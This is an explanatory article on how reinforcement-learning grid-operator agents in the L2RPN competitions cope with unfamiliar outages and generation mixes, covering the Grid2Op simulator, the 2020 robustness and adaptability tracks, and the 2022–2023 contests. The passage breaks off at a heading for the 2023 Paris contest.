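# How reinforcement-learned power grid operators perform under outages they were not trained on

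## Power lines, outages and the simulator in which the agents are trained

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power stations to towns and factories. Engineers monitor it day and night and step in when a line carries more current than it safely can. Since 2019 researchers have been training software agents to do part of this work on simulated grids, mostly for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which the French transmission operator RTE started. The agents learn by trial and error over many simulated years. Real grids also fail in ways that the training data did not include. The agents' performance during these failures is harder to assess than their performance on an ordinary day, partly because there are some outages that no operator, human or software, could handle.

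### Loading, contingencies and cascades

Current heats a power line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. The metal expands and the line sags, and if it comes too close to the ground, the current can jump across. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for competitors, names this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, which is the most current it can safely carry. The quantity to watch is the line loading, the current in the line divided by this limit. Grid2Op's *02 Observation.ipynb*, a tutorial for the simulator that the competitions use, writes this ratio as ρ (rho). A line is overloaded when its loading is above 1, or 100%.

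Power spreads over the available paths, more of it where the resistance is lower, so nobody can steer it down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, the power it was carrying moves to the remaining lines.

Three identical lines running side by side from a power station to a city, each at 60% of capacity, together carry 180% of what one line can bear. If lightning knocks out one line, the other two rise to 90% each, which is high but safe. If a second goes, the last line has to carry the whole 180%.

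Engineers call the unexpected loss of a component a contingency. A grid with one component out is in an N-1 state, and a grid with k components out is in an N-k state. Most transmission operators work to a standard called N-1 security, which requires all remaining components to stay within their limits after the loss of any single component. The three lines meet that standard but would fail an N-2 version of it. If n equal lines each carry loading x and k of them are lost, the loading on each remaining line rises to nx/(n − k). Three lines are therefore N-1 secure up to a loading of two thirds, but N-2 secure only up to one third, which would leave most of their capacity idle.

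If the same three lines start at 70% of their limits, none is overloaded, but losing one raises the other two to 105%. If they stay there, automatic protection disconnects them and the city loses its supply. This is a cascade, a chain in which each outage overloads other components and causes further outages. A single lightning strike can start one even when every line is well within its limit. In a real grid the lines are unequal and the paths cross, so finding which outage overloads which line takes a power-flow calculation, which computes the current in every line from the generation, the demand and the grid's connections.

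### Switching and redispatch

Kelly and colleagues rank an operator's remedies by cost. The cheapest are switching a line in or out and splitting or joining the connections inside a substation. Changing the output of generators costs more, and disconnecting customers is the last resort.

The two cheap remedies are topology actions. A substation is a junction where lines, generators and loads (the customers' demand, added up by area) connect to metal bars called busbars. When everything is connected to one busbar, the substation is a single node. If the operator moves some of the connections to a second busbar, the substation becomes two nodes, and power that used to pass straight through has to take another route. This needs no new equipment. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that the remotely controlled circuit breakers are already in place and can often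 withstand tens of thousands of operations. Redispatch, changing the output of generators to relieve a line, costs money because the operator has to pay producers to depart from the output settled in the market.

Topology actions are hard to handle because there are so many of them. A substation with four lines, one generator and one load has 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide its six connections between two busbars. Half are mirror images of the other half, which leaves 32. Three of those would strand the generator, the load or both on a busbar without a line, so 29 remain. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the general form of this count to find 178 actions that each change one substation on a test grid of 14 substations, and 66,810 on a grid of 36. Combining configurations across substations gives far larger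 numbers. Grid2Op's *00 Introduction.ipynb* puts the total at about 1.4 billion topologies for the 14-substation grid and roughly 2 × 10²¹ for the larger one.

Neither remedy always works. If the three lines in the example are the only route into the city, switching cannot relieve the last line at 180%, but extra generation inside the city would. If the city has no generator, the only remedy left is to cut off customers, and no operator could have succeeded where the agent failed.

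### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0.99 is typical) makes a reward now worth slightly more than the same reward later. Designers choose how the reward is calculated. One popular formula in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues gives a reward of 2 − ρ at each step when ρ, the loading of the most heavily loaded line, is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ when it is higher. An agent that collects a lot of this reward has learned to keep the highest line loading down. It has learned this only from the situations that came up in training, and nothing in the procedure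 guarantees sensible behaviour in other situations.

### One step in Grid2Op

Grid2Op, the open-source simulator used in nearly all the competitions, advances in five-minute steps, so a day has 288 steps. A scenario is one run of demand, generation and maintenance data. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which each scenario lasted a week, or 2,016 steps.

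At the start of each step, the agent observes the loading of every line, how many steps each line has been overloaded, the output of each generator, the demand at each load, the current topology (including which lines are out of service) and planned maintenance. It cannot see future demand, future generation or faults that have yet to happen.

The agent then chooses an action, which may be to do nothing. By default, it can reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step. Some versions of the environment also let it redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar output, or use storage.

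After the agent chooses an action, the simulator follows a fixed sequence described in the Grid2Op documentation. It loads the next values of demand and generation, then checks that the generators can reach their newly required outputs, since each can change its output only at a limited rate. It then carries out the switching, removes any line that is due for maintenance or under attack, and solves the power flow. An attack therefore happens after the agent has chosen its action, and the agent first sees it in the next observation.

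The overload rule stands in for the automatic protection on real lines. Grid2Op's *Parameters* page describes its two thresholds. A line may stay above the first, its thermal limit, for two steps (ten minutes). If the overload lasts longer, the simulator disconnects the line. The simulator immediately disconnects a line above the second, "hard" threshold, which Grid2Op's source code sets at twice the thermal limit. Either way, the line stays out for ten steps. After each such disconnection, the simulator solves the power flow again without the lost line and repeats the check until no more lines trip. Cascades in Grid2Op happen through this loop, and a fast one can finish within a single step, before the agent can respond.

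In the three-line example, if each line starts at 60%, a double outage leaves the last line at 180%. This is under the hard threshold, so the agent has two decisions in which to find a remedy. If each line starts at 70%, the last line would reach 210% and trip immediately, so only action taken before the outage could have saved the grid.

These numbers are defaults that each environment can override. The simulator for the first competition, in 2019, allowed three steps of overload and tripped lines instantly at 1.5 times the limit, so survival figures from different years are not quite comparable.

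A run ends early, in a "game over", if a load or a generator loses its connection, if the grid breaks into separate islands, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. The number of steps up to that point is the survival time. This rule is stricter than real operation, because losing a single load normally counts as failure in Grid2Op, while real operators can cut off some customers to save the rest. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026), a copy of the release notes, version 1.11.0 added an option to continue after an agent disconnects a load or generator, but it is off by default. The run also stops in the same way whether one town or half the network has lost power. Because Grid2Op normally computes only a settled state every five minutes, it leaves out the rapid swings in voltage and frequency that accompany many real blackouts.

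### The competition score

A scenario's score starts from the cost of operating the grid, including energy lost in the lines, redispatch and any blackout. The organisers then rescale it so that, according to Marot and colleagues, an immediate blackout scores −100, matching a do-nothing baseline agent scores 0, and finishing the scenario scores 80. The last 20 points are for running the grid cheaply. In 2020, a team's result was its average score over 24 week-long scenarios that it had not seen.

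A score of zero means the grid lasted as long as it would have untouched, so an average of these scores is not a percentage of time survived. That baseline time varies. On the 14-substation grid, with no attacks, van der Sar and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent survived 21% of the steps and completed no scenarios. An average of 40 could come from an agent that finishes half its scenarios and does no better than the baseline in the other half, or from one that gets part of the way through all of them. The difference matters to anyone interested in blackouts, but the score alone does not distinguish these cases. Survival times and counts of completed scenarios are more informative where researchers report them.

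### Inside a typical agent

In most published work, the neural network is one of several components of the agent, and the others matter a great deal when something unexpected happens on the grid.

Designers usually begin by discarding most of the possible actions. On the 36-substation grid, one much-copied team cut 66,810 actions to 208. It ran a "greedy" program, which tries every action in simulation and picks the one that most reduces the highest loading, and kept only the actions the program picked. Most agents for that grid work with between 0.3% and 1.6% of the full set. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that this method can discard actions that look poor alone but would be valuable in combination. It can also leave an agent unable to handle an unfamiliar outage, because an action that was never picked during selection is unavailable to the agent however long it trains. Some teams have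 tried to guard against this by including line outages in the selection runs, which in one case raised the set from 208 actions to 508.

An activation threshold sets the line loading at which the agent starts to intervene. While every line is below it, the agent leaves the topology alone or, in some designs, returns it step by step to a standard layout. The thresholds in the survey range from 0.6 to 1.0 and average about 0.93. A threshold is useful because needless switching can destabilise a quiet grid, and training is faster when it skips quiet periods. But the three lines at 70% are one outage away from collapse, and an agent with a threshold of 0.93 would not intervene. Such an agent can have corrective robustness, the ability to repair the situation after a line is lost, but the threshold makes it hard to achieve preventive robustness, which requires preparing the grid beforehand.

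Once activated, the agent passes the observation to its neural network, which ranks the remaining actions. Grid2Op lets an agent test an action in a power-flow calculation before carrying it out. In many designs, the agent tests the few highest-ranked actions this way and picks the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading. According to Marot and colleagues, all of the top ten teams in both tracks of the 2020 competition used this simulation function, while eight of the ten in one track and nine in the other used reinforcement learning.

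Hand-written rules handle the rest. The most common rule reconnects a line as soon as the simulator allows, on the reasoning that a grid with more lines in service is usually sturdier. One agent also disconnects a line that has been overloaded for several steps, before the protection system does.

Most published "learned" operators are hybrids. A survey by Van der Sar and colleagues lists 26 of them and concludes that all use expert rules of some kind. In the 2022 competition, the agents in second and third place had no learned component. In the survey's own experiments on the 14-substation grid without attacks, a greedy agent that simulated all of its 133 actions completed every test scenario. A trained network that chose its substation changes without such a search survived 87% of the steps and completed 79% of the scenarios, but it took only about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared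 with 370 for the greedy agent. At the greedy agent's pace, trying all 66,810 actions of the larger grid would take about three minutes per decision, and the 2020 organisers allowed 30 minutes of running time on their evaluation platform. A network that reduces the number of actions to simulate is therefore useful, even if the final choice still depends on the simulation check.

When a hybrid agent handles an outage it was not trained on, the reason may be its simulation check rather than a policy that generalises. The equations of power flow hold for every topology, including those absent from training, so the check works as well after an unfamiliar outage as after a familiar one, provided that its inputs are right and a good action is among the candidates. To find out what the network contributed, researchers have to run the agent without the check or replace the network's ranking of actions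 with another.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

In machine learning, a situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the agent's training data. On a power grid, that can mean at least four things, and an agent may cope with one but not another.

An outage may be new to the agent because the line never failed in training, or because two lines fail together and the agent has only dealt with one at a time. The action set and the network's ranking are the parts most vulnerable to such outages. Adding outages to the training is the obvious remedy, but it may make the agent perform worse on an undisturbed grid. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one set of networks on an undisturbed grid and another against an opponent, the part of the simulator that disconnects lines to test the agent. The first set completed 79% of the scenarios on the undisturbed grid, compared with only 35% for the second,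 which did slightly better against the opponent. The two sets also had different training settings, so the outages may not explain the whole gap.

An agent that has trained on each individual outage can still face an opponent that chooses its targets and times its attacks in unfamiliar ways. The opponent in the 2020 competition, for example, disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. An agent can do well against such an opponent and still have a weakness that its attacks seldom expose, but that an opponent that has learned when the agent is weakest could exploit.

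Demand and generation may shift. More wind and solar power moves the flows to other lines, so the agent can face loading patterns that were absent from its training even when the grid is intact. It then has no sudden event to respond to, but the actions it chooses most often may suit the new flows less well.

Finally, the measurements may be wrong. A faulty sensor or an intruder can make a healthy grid look overloaded, or make a real overload appear to be below the activation threshold, so that the agent does not act. This is the one kind of unfamiliar condition where a simulation check may give no protection, because a check that starts from the same false readings will predict the action's effect on a grid in a different state.

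## The 2020 robustness competition: one line attack a day

The 2020 L2RPN competition included a robustness track that tested agents against unexpected outages. Each agent ran a simulated grid for a week at a time while an opponent disconnected one line every day. The organisers told entrants in advance how the opponent worked, so the outages were less unfamiliar than the track's name suggests. A parallel track varied the mix of generation instead. Researchers still use the robustness track as a benchmark. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), for example, uses it as one of the tests for a method that combines a language model with reinforcement learning.

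### The grid and the test weeks

The grid was one third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard synthetic test network modelled loosely on a real one in the US Midwest. It had 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. Some of the loads stood in for the two thirds of the network the organisers had removed. According to *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022), the training data covered about 48 simulated years.

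The organisers then tested each agent on 24 hidden weeks, two from every month, chosen to range in difficulty. But on the official competition page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), they promised entrants an opponent "which we disclose to you", and teams could train against it for as long as they liked. The overload rules were close to the Grid2Op defaults, except that a tripped line stayed out for an hour.

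### How the opponent chose its target

Three researchers at RTE built the opponent, and *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) sets out its rules. The opponent divides the week into 24-hour periods and disconnects one line at a random moment in each. The line stays out for four hours (48 steps) whatever the agent does. Attacks never overlap, so only maintenance, an overload or the agent's own switching can disconnect a second line while the first is out.

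The opponent can attack only ten of the 59 lines. All ten also go out of service for planned maintenance in the scenarios. Omnes and colleagues chose them to keep the competition from becoming too hard, since an agent would already have had to run the grid without each of them. Unlike attacks, maintenance is known to the agent in advance.

To choose among the ten, the opponent compares each line's present loading ρᵢ with that line's own average loading αᵢ. The chance of attacking line i is

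pᵢ = (ρᵢ/αᵢ) / Σⱼ (ρⱼ/αⱼ).

Suppose there were only three lines the opponent could attack. Line A usually runs at 50% of its limit and is now at 60%, a ratio of 1.2. Line B usually runs at 80% and is now at 72%, and line C usually runs at 40% and is now at 36%, so both have a ratio of 0.9. The ratios add up to 3.0, which gives A a 40% chance of being the target and B and C 30% each. A is the most likely target even though B is the most heavily loaded. If the opponent chose by current loading alone, B would be the most likely target at 43%, and C would have a 21% chance.

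The opponent favoured lines that were busier than usual for them, and when every line was near its average it picked almost evenly. It was therefore less harsh than the common description, that it disconnects the most heavily loaded lines, suggests. Omnes and colleagues wanted dangerous attacks, but they also wanted attacks spread over the ten lines, partly for realism and partly so that entrants could not guess the next target. These aims conflicted, so they compromised by dividing each line's load by its average.

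An agent that survived all 24 weeks would face 168 attacks, about 17 per line, and would spend a sixth of its time with an attacked line out. It could also exploit the timetable, since after one attack the next could not come before the following 24-hour period. The organisers loosened this a year later. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which the number and length of the attacks varied, although the ten lines stayed the same.

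A much stronger test is possible in theory. Omnes and colleagues define an optimal opponent as the one that minimises the agent's total reward when the agent plays its own best policy. An agent that could withstand that opponent could withstand any other opponent bound by the same limits. But a competition needs one fixed opponent for everybody, and training a good one would have required reliable and varied agents to train it against, which did not yet exist. Success against the fixed opponent does not guarantee that an agent could withstand other opponents under the same limits.

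### The leaderboard

Baidu's agent won with 59.26 points. Huawei's came second with 46.89, followed by State Grid of China with 44.62 and a team called Geirina with 43.16. The organisers' expert system, a program of hand-written rules, scored about 25, and around 15 entrants beat it. According to Marot and colleagues, the fifth-placed team scored 41.38 with an agent that had no learned component and ran simulations over a short list of actions. No agent earned any of the 20 points available for running the grid cheaply.

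Halfway through the competition, the three leading teams were stuck at around 45 points. Baidu got past this ten days before the end by changing how it trained its network. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. At each decision, the network ranks the actions and passes the top 100 to the simulation check, which discards the illegal ones and makes the final choice. Ordinary training cannot adjust the network through the simulation check, because the simulator gives no gradient (a measure of how a small change in the network would alter the result). Baidu used evolution strategies instead. The team made many copies of the network, added random noise to each, ran them all on the grid, and moved the original towards the copies that scored highest. One round took about 10,000 runs and an hour on 500 processors,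 and the agent needed about a hundred rounds.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much of the performance came from the search. When the network passed on only its top action, the agent did about as well as earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and it improved steadily as the network passed on more actions. Among agents that all searched 100 actions when tested, those whose networks had trained with longer lists of actions did better, so the training had also improved the candidates themselves.

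Second and fifth place were only 5.5 points apart, and a different draw of attacks might well have reordered them. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) ran several agents through the same 24 weeks with 30 different random seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's random draws. Each active agent's score had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and a rule-based program taken from Huawei's entry scored anywhere from 30 to 47. The scoring formula adds to the noise. Marot and colleagues found that failing a few steps earlier could lower an agent's score in a scenario by up to 20 points. Baidu's 12-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

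### Nine weeks that nobody finished

In nine of the 24 weeks, no agent lasted to the end. Almost all of these weeks were in winter, when demand is higher and the lines can carry less extra current. Lehna and colleagues found the same pattern with their own agents, which had the most trouble from November to March.

These nine weeks are where it matters most whether an operator could have done better. Marot and colleagues looked at the state of the grid when the agents failed and sorted the weeks by what a rescue would have taken:

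- Four weeks (one each in January, April, October and November) looked hard but feasible with topology actions alone.
- Three weeks (in February, March and December) seemed to need redispatch as well, which the rules allowed.
- Two weeks (in November and December) looked nearly impossible without voltage control or cutting off some customers, and the competition offered neither.

On this reading, seven of the nine are failures of the agents. But experts sorted them by judgement after the event. Nobody searched for a sequence of actions that would have saved each week, and the organisers point out that it is often hard to know in advance whether a scenario can be completed.

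One of the two "nearly impossible" weeks shows how uncertain the sorting is. At six in the morning on 11 December, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines, overloading some of them, while demand kept rising until ten. Only Baidu's agent survived. It took 20 actions in four hours across seven substations, in combinations of three to five at a time, and Marot and colleagues describe some of these sequences as superhuman. A little later the agent failed after another attack, which they thought a human operator could most probably have handled. If so, the second attack was survivable, and the whole week may have been too.

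### Agents from a contest without attacks

Earlier in 2020, the organisers had run a contest for the WCCI conference on the same grid, with no opponent. Omnes and colleagues tested three leading agents from the robustness track, one leading agent from the earlier contest and two simple baselines under the conditions of both contests.

| Agent | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Points lost |
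|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| Huawei, robustness track | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| State Grid of China, robustness track | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| Leading agent from the earlier contest | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |
| Do-nothing agent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Baidu's agent from the earlier contest kept only a third of its score when the attacks began, while Baidu's robustness-track agent kept 86%. The likely reason is that the agents in the robustness track had trained against the opponent and the earlier agent had not.

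Omnes and colleagues say they cannot draw a full conclusion from the one strong agent they had from the contest without attacks. That agent also differed from the others in its design and training, and its rivals came from a later competition, so the opponent was only one of several differences. State Grid's agent also fits the simple explanation poorly, because it came from the robustness track and still lost 29 points. Omnes and colleagues note that it had failed one scenario even without attacks, and that its high score without attacks came from low energy losses.

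All three robustness-track agents also beat the earlier agent on the undisturbed grid. This seems to conflict with van der Sar and colleagues' experiment on the 14-substation grid, where networks trained against an opponent did much worse without disturbances. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training with outages, so it is still unclear whether such training makes an agent perform worse on an undisturbed grid.

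Baidu's agent has 61.05 points in this table and 59.26 on the leaderboard, and Huawei's has 52.42 and 46.89. Neither paper explains the differences, but two causes are likely. Omnes and colleagues ran the agents themselves, and a new draw of attacks can change a score by several points. The organisers also kept two hidden sets of weeks, one for the months when teams could resubmit and another for the final ranking. The table's figures may come from the first set, because Chauhan and colleagues report the same 61.05 and 52.42 as scores on a hidden set to which teams could upload their agents.

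Chauhan and colleagues also counted completed weeks on that set. Baidu's agent finished 16 of the 24, Huawei's 13 and an expert system 6. At 80 points for each completed week, Baidu's 16 would account for 53 of its 61 points.

Chauhan and colleagues also report that Huawei's agent collapsed on another 24 weeks, which had come with the starting kit. It scored 3.96 and completed none of them, while Baidu's agent scored 61.06. They blame overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned the details of its training data too closely. A software fault looks at least as likely. In their version of the contest without attacks, Huawei's agent scored 51.1, barely better than the do-nothing agent's 50.09. Omnes and colleagues had found it 64 points better than doing nothing in that contest. Lehna and colleagues, using a later release of Grid2Op, found that the agent performed poorly with all 30 seeds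 on the competition's own test weeks. An agent that no longer runs properly would produce all of these results, so they are weak evidence about how it responds to unfamiliar weeks.

### Preparing for an outage and repairing the damage

An agent earns the same competition score whether it prepared the grid for an attack (preventive robustness) or repaired the damage afterwards (corrective robustness). Omnes and colleagues therefore designed the N-1 reward, which measures only preventive robustness.

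At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines in turn, before the agent had a chance to respond. A line's stability score S is 1 if its loss overloads nothing anywhere on the grid and 0 if it causes an overload. They put the ten scores in order, lowest first, and added them up with weights that shrink quickly:

R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/9).

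The constant λ sets how much the worst cases count. With λ at zero, R is the number of lines whose loss the grid can withstand, and with a very large λ only the worst line matters. Omnes and colleagues set λ so that the worst 20% of the lines, two out of ten, carry 95% of the weight. This makes λ about 13.5 and each weight about 22% of the one before it. If the grid can withstand the loss of any one of the ten lines, R is at its maximum of about 1.29. If losing one of the lines would cause an overload, R falls to 22% of the maximum, and if two would, to 5%. A plain average would fall only to 90% and 80%. R is therefore close to a pass-or-fail test of N-1 security, restricted to ten lines.

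They ran the agents through the 24 test weeks with the opponent switched off and recorded R. For every agent, R tended to fall as demand rose, and in some weeks of high demand no agent kept the grid secure for long. Baidu's agent was clearly ahead at all times of the week and in almost every scenario. It also had a lower chance of an overload than the line-reconnecting baseline after the loss of each of the ten lines.

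The agents from Huawei and State Grid were hardly better prepared than that baseline, yet they scored 52.42 and 45.00 under attack, while the baseline scored 10.76. Most of the difference must therefore come from what they did once trouble had started. Omnes and colleagues also think these agents "most probably rely strongly on their corrective capacities", although they did not measure correction. The design of Huawei's agent fits this explanation. According to Lehna and colleagues, below its activation threshold of 0.9 the agent only reconnected lines.

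The N-1 reward counts a simulated overload of 105%, which an agent has time to clear, the same as an instant trip at 210%. An agent therefore gets no credit for keeping its potential overloads mild, even though this is useful preparation.

Lehna and colleagues tried adding hand-coded prevention to the rule-based program from Huawei's entry, which searches greedily over a short list of actions. Their version simulates each action together with the loss of each line in a chosen set, then picks the action whose highest loading across those simulations is lowest. With this change and a longer list of actions, the average score rose from 38.44 to 41.88. Returning the substations to their standard layout in calm periods raised it to 48.90. A learned agent with the same additions scored 49.12, a difference well within what chance could produce.

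Prevention thus helps, and an agent does not have to learn it, but learning it saves time. Checking 300 actions against ten possible outages takes 3,000 power-flow calculations per decision. Omnes and colleagues give this saving as the main argument for training against an opponent, because Baidu's agent kept the grid better prepared without running any N-1 simulations while it operated.

### What counted as robust

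The opponent never attacked the other 49 lines on the grid, and the N-1 reward did not cover them, though they could still trip through overload. Omnes and colleagues base their claim that Baidu's agent was robust "in the whole grid" on the ten attackable lines, which lie in different parts of it. An operator working to the real N-1 standard has to be ready to lose any of the 59 lines, or a power station. The opponent also never attacked two lines at once, although 59 lines form 1,711 possible pairs.

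The competition tested whether agents could withstand a known opponent that took out one of ten listed lines at a time, for a known number of hours. The agents faced new weeks of demand and could not predict when an attack would come, so they could not pass by memorising answers. But an agent trained on the competition's data had already seen all ten outages, and it had no reason to learn to protect lines that were never attacked. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested Baidu's winning agent against tougher opponents that could attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours.

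## The 2020 adaptability competition: unfamiliar mixes of generation

The parallel track of the 2020 competition, which had no opponent, tested whether agents could cope with a change in the mix of power sources. Entrants trained their agents on weeks with several known shares of renewable energy, and the organisers then ran the agents on weeks with undisclosed shares.

### Training mixes and test mixes

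This track used the whole IEEE 118-bus system, with 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators and 99 loads. The *Available environments* page of the Grid2Op simulator's documentation lists planned maintenance for this grid but no attacks. The smaller of the grid's two training sets contains ten simulated years for each of five generation mixes.

Marot and colleagues say the training mixes ran from 10% renewables ("1x") to 30% ("3x"). Slides by Marot (2022), one of the organisers, titled *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, list training mixes of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the base level and test mixes of 1.7, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2 times. Agents therefore trained at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% renewables and were tested at 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. The last test mix was slightly above the training range, although the organisers had described the test mixes as lying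 within it.

These mixes were only mildly unfamiliar. The percentages are averages over long periods, so a windy night in the 15% mix can have a higher share of renewable power than a calm evening in the 30% mix. An agent running the grid at 17% would meet few moments unlike any in its training. It could also observe the output of every generator, and therefore the current mix. Only the 32% mix was likely to include many hours with more wind and solar output than the training data contained.

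### Seven weeks that nobody finished

Baidu won again, with 51.06 points. A simple expert system came second with 49.32, State Grid of China third with 49.26 and Geirina fourth with 42.70. The fifth team scored 28.02.

No agent completed seven particular weeks of the 24 in the test, none of which were at 17% or 22% renewables. An agent that completed the other 17 weeks and earned no points on these seven would score 56.7, so Baidu's agent probably failed at least one week that a rival completed.

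Marot and colleagues also judged which of the seven an agent could have saved:

| Renewables in the test mix | Nearest training mixes | Unfinished weeks | Infeasible from the start | Tough but possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% and 20% | 0 | – | – |
| 22% | 20% and 25% | 0 | – | – |
| 27% | 25% and 30% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 32% | 30% only | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The three infeasible weeks began with many lines already overloaded, so the agent had no chance to prepare. The limits on actions per step kept it from relieving them all in time. Marot and colleagues recommend filtering out weeks that start this way in future contests.

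Apart from those three weeks, all the failures occurred at 32%, the only mix outside the training range. If the test weeks were split evenly among the mixes, each mix had six, and five of the six at 32% were weeks that no agent finished.

### Poor extrapolation or a harder grid

Either poor extrapolation or a grid that was harder to operate would produce this pattern, because the 32% mix was both the only one beyond the training range and the one with the most renewable power to move.

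Every test mix was two percentage points above the nearest training mix, and the 32% mix differed only in having no training mix above it. Even this small step beyond the training range can make the grid physically harder to operate, because going from 30% to 32% means about 7% more renewable energy. If a line carries only the output of wind farms, and that output grows in proportion, a peak at 95% of the line's limit in training would rise to 101% in the test.

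The four weeks that looked possible all had a problem of this sort. In each, a large renewable output strained the lines around substation 61, and in some there were overloads in the south of the grid at the same time. The expert system, which had no trained network that could extrapolate badly, also failed in these weeks. Its short list of actions may have suited the training mixes better than the 32% mix, but the failures would then be due to actions missing from the list rather than to poor extrapolation.

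The main cause therefore seems more likely to be that the grid was harder to run, though the competition did not settle it. To test this, researchers could train an agent on weeks at 32% and above and run it on the same test weeks. If it finished them, the original agents had lacked the right experience. If it also failed, an exhaustive search for actions that would have prevented the failures could show whether any agent could have finished those weeks.

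### What the expert system's score says about learning

The second-place entry was an expert system that simulated actions from an ordered list of 200 topology changes. It finished 1.74 points behind Baidu, or about half a week, since each completed week adds 3.3 points to the average. Marot and colleagues concluded that results like this one set "bounds on the added value of Machine Learning" in these problems.

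However, the organisers' website, L2RPN's *Competitions*, credits second place in both tracks to the same group from Huawei and the universities of Tsinghua and Zhejiang. That group entered a learned agent in the robustness track. According to Marot and colleagues, its search program alone scored around 40 to 45 in that track, a network trained to imitate the program scored 40, and reinforcement learning then raised the network's score to nearly 50. Learning thus added perhaps five to ten points over search on the smaller grid.

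The group may have run out of time to do the same on the larger one. Marot and colleagues report that some teams spent about two months on one track and only two or three weeks on the other. So the expert system's success does not mean that its designers tried learning and found it useless.

The result shows how far a program can get on unfamiliar mixes with simulation and a well-chosen list of actions. Baidu's agent also relied on simulation, so it is unclear how much of its 51.06 points depended on its neural network. The two agents also used different action lists and rules, so the 1.74-point gap between their scores does not measure what learning added.

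Marot concludes in his slides that machine learning generalised better than expert systems. That is a fair conclusion about the organisers' own expert system, which most of the leading entries beat easily, but it is hard to reconcile with second place in the one track designed to test generalisation across mixes. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) presents the importance of combining machine learning with simulation as the main lesson of 2020. The adaptability results support simulation much more strongly than they support learning.

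### 2022: a grid for 2050

The 2022 competition moved to a much greener grid. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes its design, which drew on RTE's scenarios for a carbon-neutral France in 2050. Fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of the electricity, and van der Sar and colleagues report a 40% share for wind and solar. The grid again had 118 substations but now included seven batteries, and agents could curtail renewable output as well as switch lines and redispatch generators. The opponent returned and attacked one line at a time.

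Although this mix was new to the competition, agents could train on it before the test. Entrants received 32 simulated years of data with this mix and could generate more. The organisers chose the hidden test weeks by the same criteria as the sample weeks. A good score therefore showed that an agent could run a grid with very little fossil generation after training on one, but did not show how an agent trained on today's mix would perform there.

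The organisers' baseline agent provides limited evidence about unfamiliar weeks. In preliminary experiments, Serré and colleagues found that training on all the available scenarios gave worse results than training on selected ones, so they used scenarios from a single week in February, the hardest of the year. Their best agent scored 26.80 on the test weeks, well ahead of both doing nothing and using the hand-written rules alone. Training on one hard week therefore helped somewhat on other weeks, but the agent worked best with an activation threshold of 0.99, which left most decisions to the rules.

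They also combined 14 trained agents by simulating the action each proposed and taking the best. In some weeks the combination beat all 14 agents, but its average on the test weeks was 24.47, slightly below the best single agent's.

The company enliteAI won with an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A trained network picked out promising actions, and the agent then simulated sequences of them several steps ahead. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that enliteAI first cut the number of topology actions to 2,000. If topology actions alone could not clear an overload, a separate optimiser looked for a redispatch. If that failed too, the agent tried redispatch together with each of its five best topology actions.

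Neither of the next two agents used learning. The runner-up searched 314 topology actions by brute force and used a mathematical optimiser for redispatch. Its designers had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on the search. The third agent tested 1,000 randomly chosen line switches, combined with redispatch, and took whichever most reduced the highest loading. It did not reconfigure substations.

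### 2023: the Delft contest

Two contests followed in 2023. Delft University of Technology reused the 2022 environment for the smaller one. The organisers' slides, *Learning to Run a Power Network* (TU Delft, 2023), report 12 teams and 410 submissions. A team from the University of California, Santa Cruz won with 58.98 points. A team led from Beihang University came second, with listed scores of 54.44 and 52.01. Chauhan and Baranwal, two of the three researchers behind PowRL, came third with 42.44.

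The test weeks were again new but of a familiar kind. CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) described a validation set "selected with the same rules as the test dataset". These scores are not comparable with Baidu's 51.06 in 2020 because a different do-nothing baseline set the zero point, so they do not show that agents had become better at handling renewables.

### 2023: the Paris contest, with three attacks at once

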